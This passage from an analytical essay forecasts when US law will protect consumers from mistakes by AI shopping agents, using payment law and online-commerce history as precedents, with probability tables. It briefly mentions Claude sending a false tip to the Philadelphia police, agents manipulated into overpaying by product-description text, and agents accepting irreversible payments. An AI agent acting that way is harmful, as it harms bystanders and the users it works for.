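Consumer groups see problems with the same act. Rust (2026), in a statement for the Consumer Federation of America, notes that the act is almost fifty years old and describes how much has changed since, including the constant theft of personal data. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) told Congress that ambiguity in the law leaves people with too little protection against fraud on payment apps, and asked for an update. The rule that would probably make the woman in Ohio liable for the $480 printer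 also comes from this act. An early law on AI agents could become outdated in the same way.

Payment law is still the closer precedent on who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. The statutes of the 1970s moved losses from customers to large companies that did not want them, as a law on agents' mistakes would. But Congress passed a great deal of consumer law in that decade, and if Marchant is right that lawmaking has slowed since, the lags from that period underestimate how long a law would take now.

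The table shows the date that each class implies for AI agents.

| Past laws | Typical lag | Same lag for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| ESIGN | 5.9 years | End of 2030 |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act, from the first American cash machine | 9.2 years | Spring 2034 |
| Six responses to online harms, from the first sign of each harm | 10.3 years | Mid-2035 |
| Credit card liability cap, from BankAmericard | 12.1 years | Early 2037 |
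| Six responses to online harms, from August 1994 | 12.9 years | Late 2037 |
| Credit card billing disputes, from BankAmericard | 16.1 years | Early 2041 |
| Six responses plus the missing privacy law, from August 1994 | 16.4 years | Mid-2041 |

The lags for the three payment laws fall within the range of the six online ones, and pooling all nine moves the median only from 12.9 years to 12.1. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because two of the three payment lags share a start date that is open to argument. Diners Club had issued charge cards since 1950, and counting from then would make those two lags about 21 and 25 years.

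### Premise 3: the same forces determine the speed

After 1994, Congress acted quickly when nobody with influence expected a law to hurt them, and slowly when an organised group gained from delay. Nothing suggests this has changed, and Amazon's resistance to outside AI agents fits the pattern.

Companies accepted a consumer consent rule to get ESIGN and limits on marketing to get CAN-SPAM. But they have little enabling law left to ask for. UETA already lets an agent make a binding contract, so consumer groups cannot offer to support such a law in exchange for protections.

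Companies now want access to websites and clarity about liability. They are divided over access, because any access an agent company gains is a loss for Amazon. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity has also given agent companies, without a statute, part of what they wanted, so they may be less willing to accept the duties that Warner attached to it.

Clarity about liability looks like a more promising basis for a bargain. Clemens, writing for a think tank that generally favours new technology, wants the CFPB to say that customers who authorize an agent do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected. His reasons are mostly commercial. He expects companies that are unsure of the rules to build that uncertainty into their prices, and he thinks costly workarounds are more likely to become standard the longer agents spread without clear rules. Since few adults yet trust AI with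 a transaction, agent companies might well gain from a rule that protected their customers, as banks did from the $50 cap.

Hardly anyone in the industry is asking Congress for that rule. At the bankers' symposium, only "a distinct minority" favoured legislation. Others argued that early answers from regulators might become permanent and stifle new products. The association concluded that changes in the law were unlikely soon and might be unnecessary. It suggested that companies write private network rules instead. The CFPB could act without Congress, and in August 2025 it asked for comments on who may act as a customer's "representative" in sharing financial data. But it had issued nothing on agents' mistakes by November 2026.

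The premise therefore still holds, but in a form that implies a slower legal response. If the same forces apply, a law on agents' mistakes should follow the path of the protective laws rather than that of ESIGN, which took 5.9 years.

Wider alarm about AI could speed up legislation on shopping agents. On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for regulating the most advanced AI models. *Push for Mandatory AI Safety Rules Gains Momentum in Washington* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as a possible preview of a federal push. A large AI safety bill could easily include a few sections on shopping agents, as spending bills did for children's privacy and cybersquatting. But such a bill would also face opposition. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked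 a different AI bill of Warner's in the Senate. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed at about the same time.

### The odds for S. 5051

Most bills never become law. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills and enacted fewer than 300 laws, a success rate under 2%. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so senators had introduced at least 5,050 bills before Warner's, S. 5051.

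That rate is a little too pessimistic as a starting point, because leaders often copy the text of a failed bill into a larger one that passes, which is how COPPA became law. Bills can also pass quickly, as Rockefeller's bill on discount clubs did in about seven months. But Rockefeller chaired the committee responsible and had spent a year collecting evidence, while Warner has no comparable evidence of losses and less than a month before this Congress ends. S. 5051 probably has well under a 1% chance of becoming law by 3 January 2027.

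The bill matters more as a first draft, because later sponsors can start from its text, as ESIGN's sponsors started from UETA. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026) cites Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, who calls it the first draft federal law aimed squarely at the power of AI agents.

The chance of some federal law on agents is larger than the chance of this one. If Congress is equally likely to act in each two-year term, a median lag of 12.9 years implies roughly a 10% chance per term. If nothing passes by January 2027, the chance that one of the next two Congresses passes a law by the end of 2030 would be about 19%. The assumption is crude, since the chance probably rises as losses mount, but later events can test the estimate.

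### Premise 4: the technology changes at a similar speed

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the task length at which public models succeed half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by the time of the paper. If the trend continued through a two-year Congress, it would double between six and seven times, and models at the end could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as at the start.

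Online shopping changed more slowly, taking more than 25 years to grow from under 1% of American retail sales to 17%. A senator who introduced a bill about online shops in 1999 could expect them to look much the same when it passed, but a bill that describes the AI agents of 2027 may be out of date before it passes.

No one can extend the trend indefinitely. Over the 5.9 years that ESIGN took, the same doubling rate would lengthen tasks more than 800,000-fold, to jobs that would take one person over 10,000 years. Benchmark tasks also tend to have clear answers, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times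 as long as Google's. He also found that the gap widened between June and October. He accepts that the models' abilities are impressive and credits METR with trying to fix the problem.

The dispute matters less for shopping. Choosing a printer takes a person perhaps an hour, and models could already handle tasks of that length in early 2025, so handling longer ones would not make an agent much better at it. Accuracy matters more, and the better models are already a good deal more accurate than they were. Being able to do longer tasks would change what people hand over to agents. The bankers' symposium discussed agents that switch a customer's insurer, move her savings, negotiate with a shop's agent and pursue her insurance claims. A law written for wrong purchases might not fit an agent that cancelled her health insurance.

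Fast change could also shorten the lag. Congress acted on spam soon after it became a large share of e-mail. Legislators may respond more to the size of a problem than to how long it has existed, and orders placed by AI agents are growing much faster than online sales ever did.

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that a change of units can alter a forecast, and they advised looking for the unit that makes past cases easiest to compare. The six responses can be measured by online shops' share of retail sales instead of in years. According to Census Bureau figures, that share was less than 1% when Congress passed the laws on children's data and domain names, about 2% at the time of CAN-SPAM, between 4% and 5% for ROSCA, nearly 10% for *Wayfair* and about 15% for the INFORM Consumers Act. The median is about 3%.

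Agents now handle between 0.03% and 0.15% of retail sales. If that share quadrupled every year, far slower than the sixteenfold rise Forter saw in 90 days, agents would reach 3% between early 2029 and early 2030. Measuring the same six cases in years instead of share of sales gives a date of late 2037.

Neither unit is clearly right. Market share fits the spam case but not sales tax, where states had official estimates of large losses for nearly two decades before the law changed. Congress also cannot work a hundred times faster to match the software, since a hearing, a markup and two floor votes take about as long as they did in 1998. If agents spread as fast as the market-share calculation assumes while Congress keeps to its old pace, the harm during the gap will be much larger than it was for online shops, even if the gap isn't any longer.

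### Harms most likely to recur

The history of online commerce is a better guide to which harms will go unaddressed than to when the law will act. Losses that buyers do not notice are the most likely to last, as the discount clubs' charges did. If an agent overpaid because of a sentence in a product description, or because its maker earned a commission, each user would lose a little and probably not find out, while companies that could lobby would gain a steady income.

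Subscription traps could return in a new form even though ROSCA already requires the customer's informed consent. Participants in the bankers' symposium could not say whether an agent can receive a legally required notice, or give consent, for its user. Some thought agents would read dense terms better than people do, while others worried that people would never see the terms. A seller could argue that an agent that accepted a free trial had understood the terms. The gap may be short in this case, because the FTC can sue under ROSCA and test the question in court.

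Irreversible payments are another risk. The closest current equivalent to the money orders of the early auction sites is x402, a protocol backed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins. It has no mechanism for refunds or chargebacks. A dishonest seller could offer agents a small discount for paying that way, and an agent looking for the lowest price might accept. Some people at the symposium feared a "race to the bottom", in which new payment networks attract companies by limiting what they owe to customers.

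Loss of privacy will probably last longest, because there is still no law against it after 32 years. One symposium participant suggested that the agents with the most data about their users would be the most successful, and many others agreed. An agent that manages a household's shopping, bills and appointments may learn more about its members than any shop has.

Large companies should fare better, as trademark owners did in the 1990s. Shops that face a wave of chargebacks will complain to the card networks, which can change their rules without waiting for Congress.

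Online commerce offers no real precedent for harm to bystanders, such as the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. A web shop that malfunctioned in 1996 mostly hurt its own customers.

### Events that would test the forecast

For the federal entries in the table, a law counts if it mentions automated or AI agents and either gives their users a right or remedy or forbids a practice that harms those users. Warner's bill would count if enacted, but a law that only required safety tests for new models would not. The 19% and 44% forecasts are calculated from the 10% rate per Congress, and the others are judgments.

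| Deadline | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | S. 5051 becomes law | Under 1% |
| End of 2027 | Visa or Mastercard promises to cover purchases in which an agent broke its user's recorded limit | 40% |
| End of 2028 | The FTC sues over purchases by a shopping agent, using existing law | 50% |
| End of 2028 | The CFPB states in a rule or its official commentary how Regulation E treats AI agents | 20% |
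| End of 2028 | A state enacts a law that decides who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions | 35% |
| End of 2028 | The Uniform Law Commission appoints a committee to draft an act on AI agents | 40% |
| End of 2030 | The EU's rules on purchase confirmations by agents apply | 55% |
| End of 2030 | Congress enacts a law on agents that meets the definition | 19% |
| End of 2037 | Congress enacts a law on agents that meets the definition | 44% |

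Anyone can score these forecasts with a method that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. A 19% forecast scores about 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.66 if it does. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so a set of forecasts that averages more than 0.25 is less useful than giving every event even odds.

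The timing of a federal law will be the best test of whether online commerce was the right reference class. The quickest of the six responses took 4.2 years, which for agents would mean spring 2029. If Congress passes a qualifying law before then, that law will have come sooner than every protective law in the record, and market share will look like a better predictor of timing than elapsed time. If no law has passed by the end of 2030, we will learn very little, because most of the classes in the comparison implied a longer wait.
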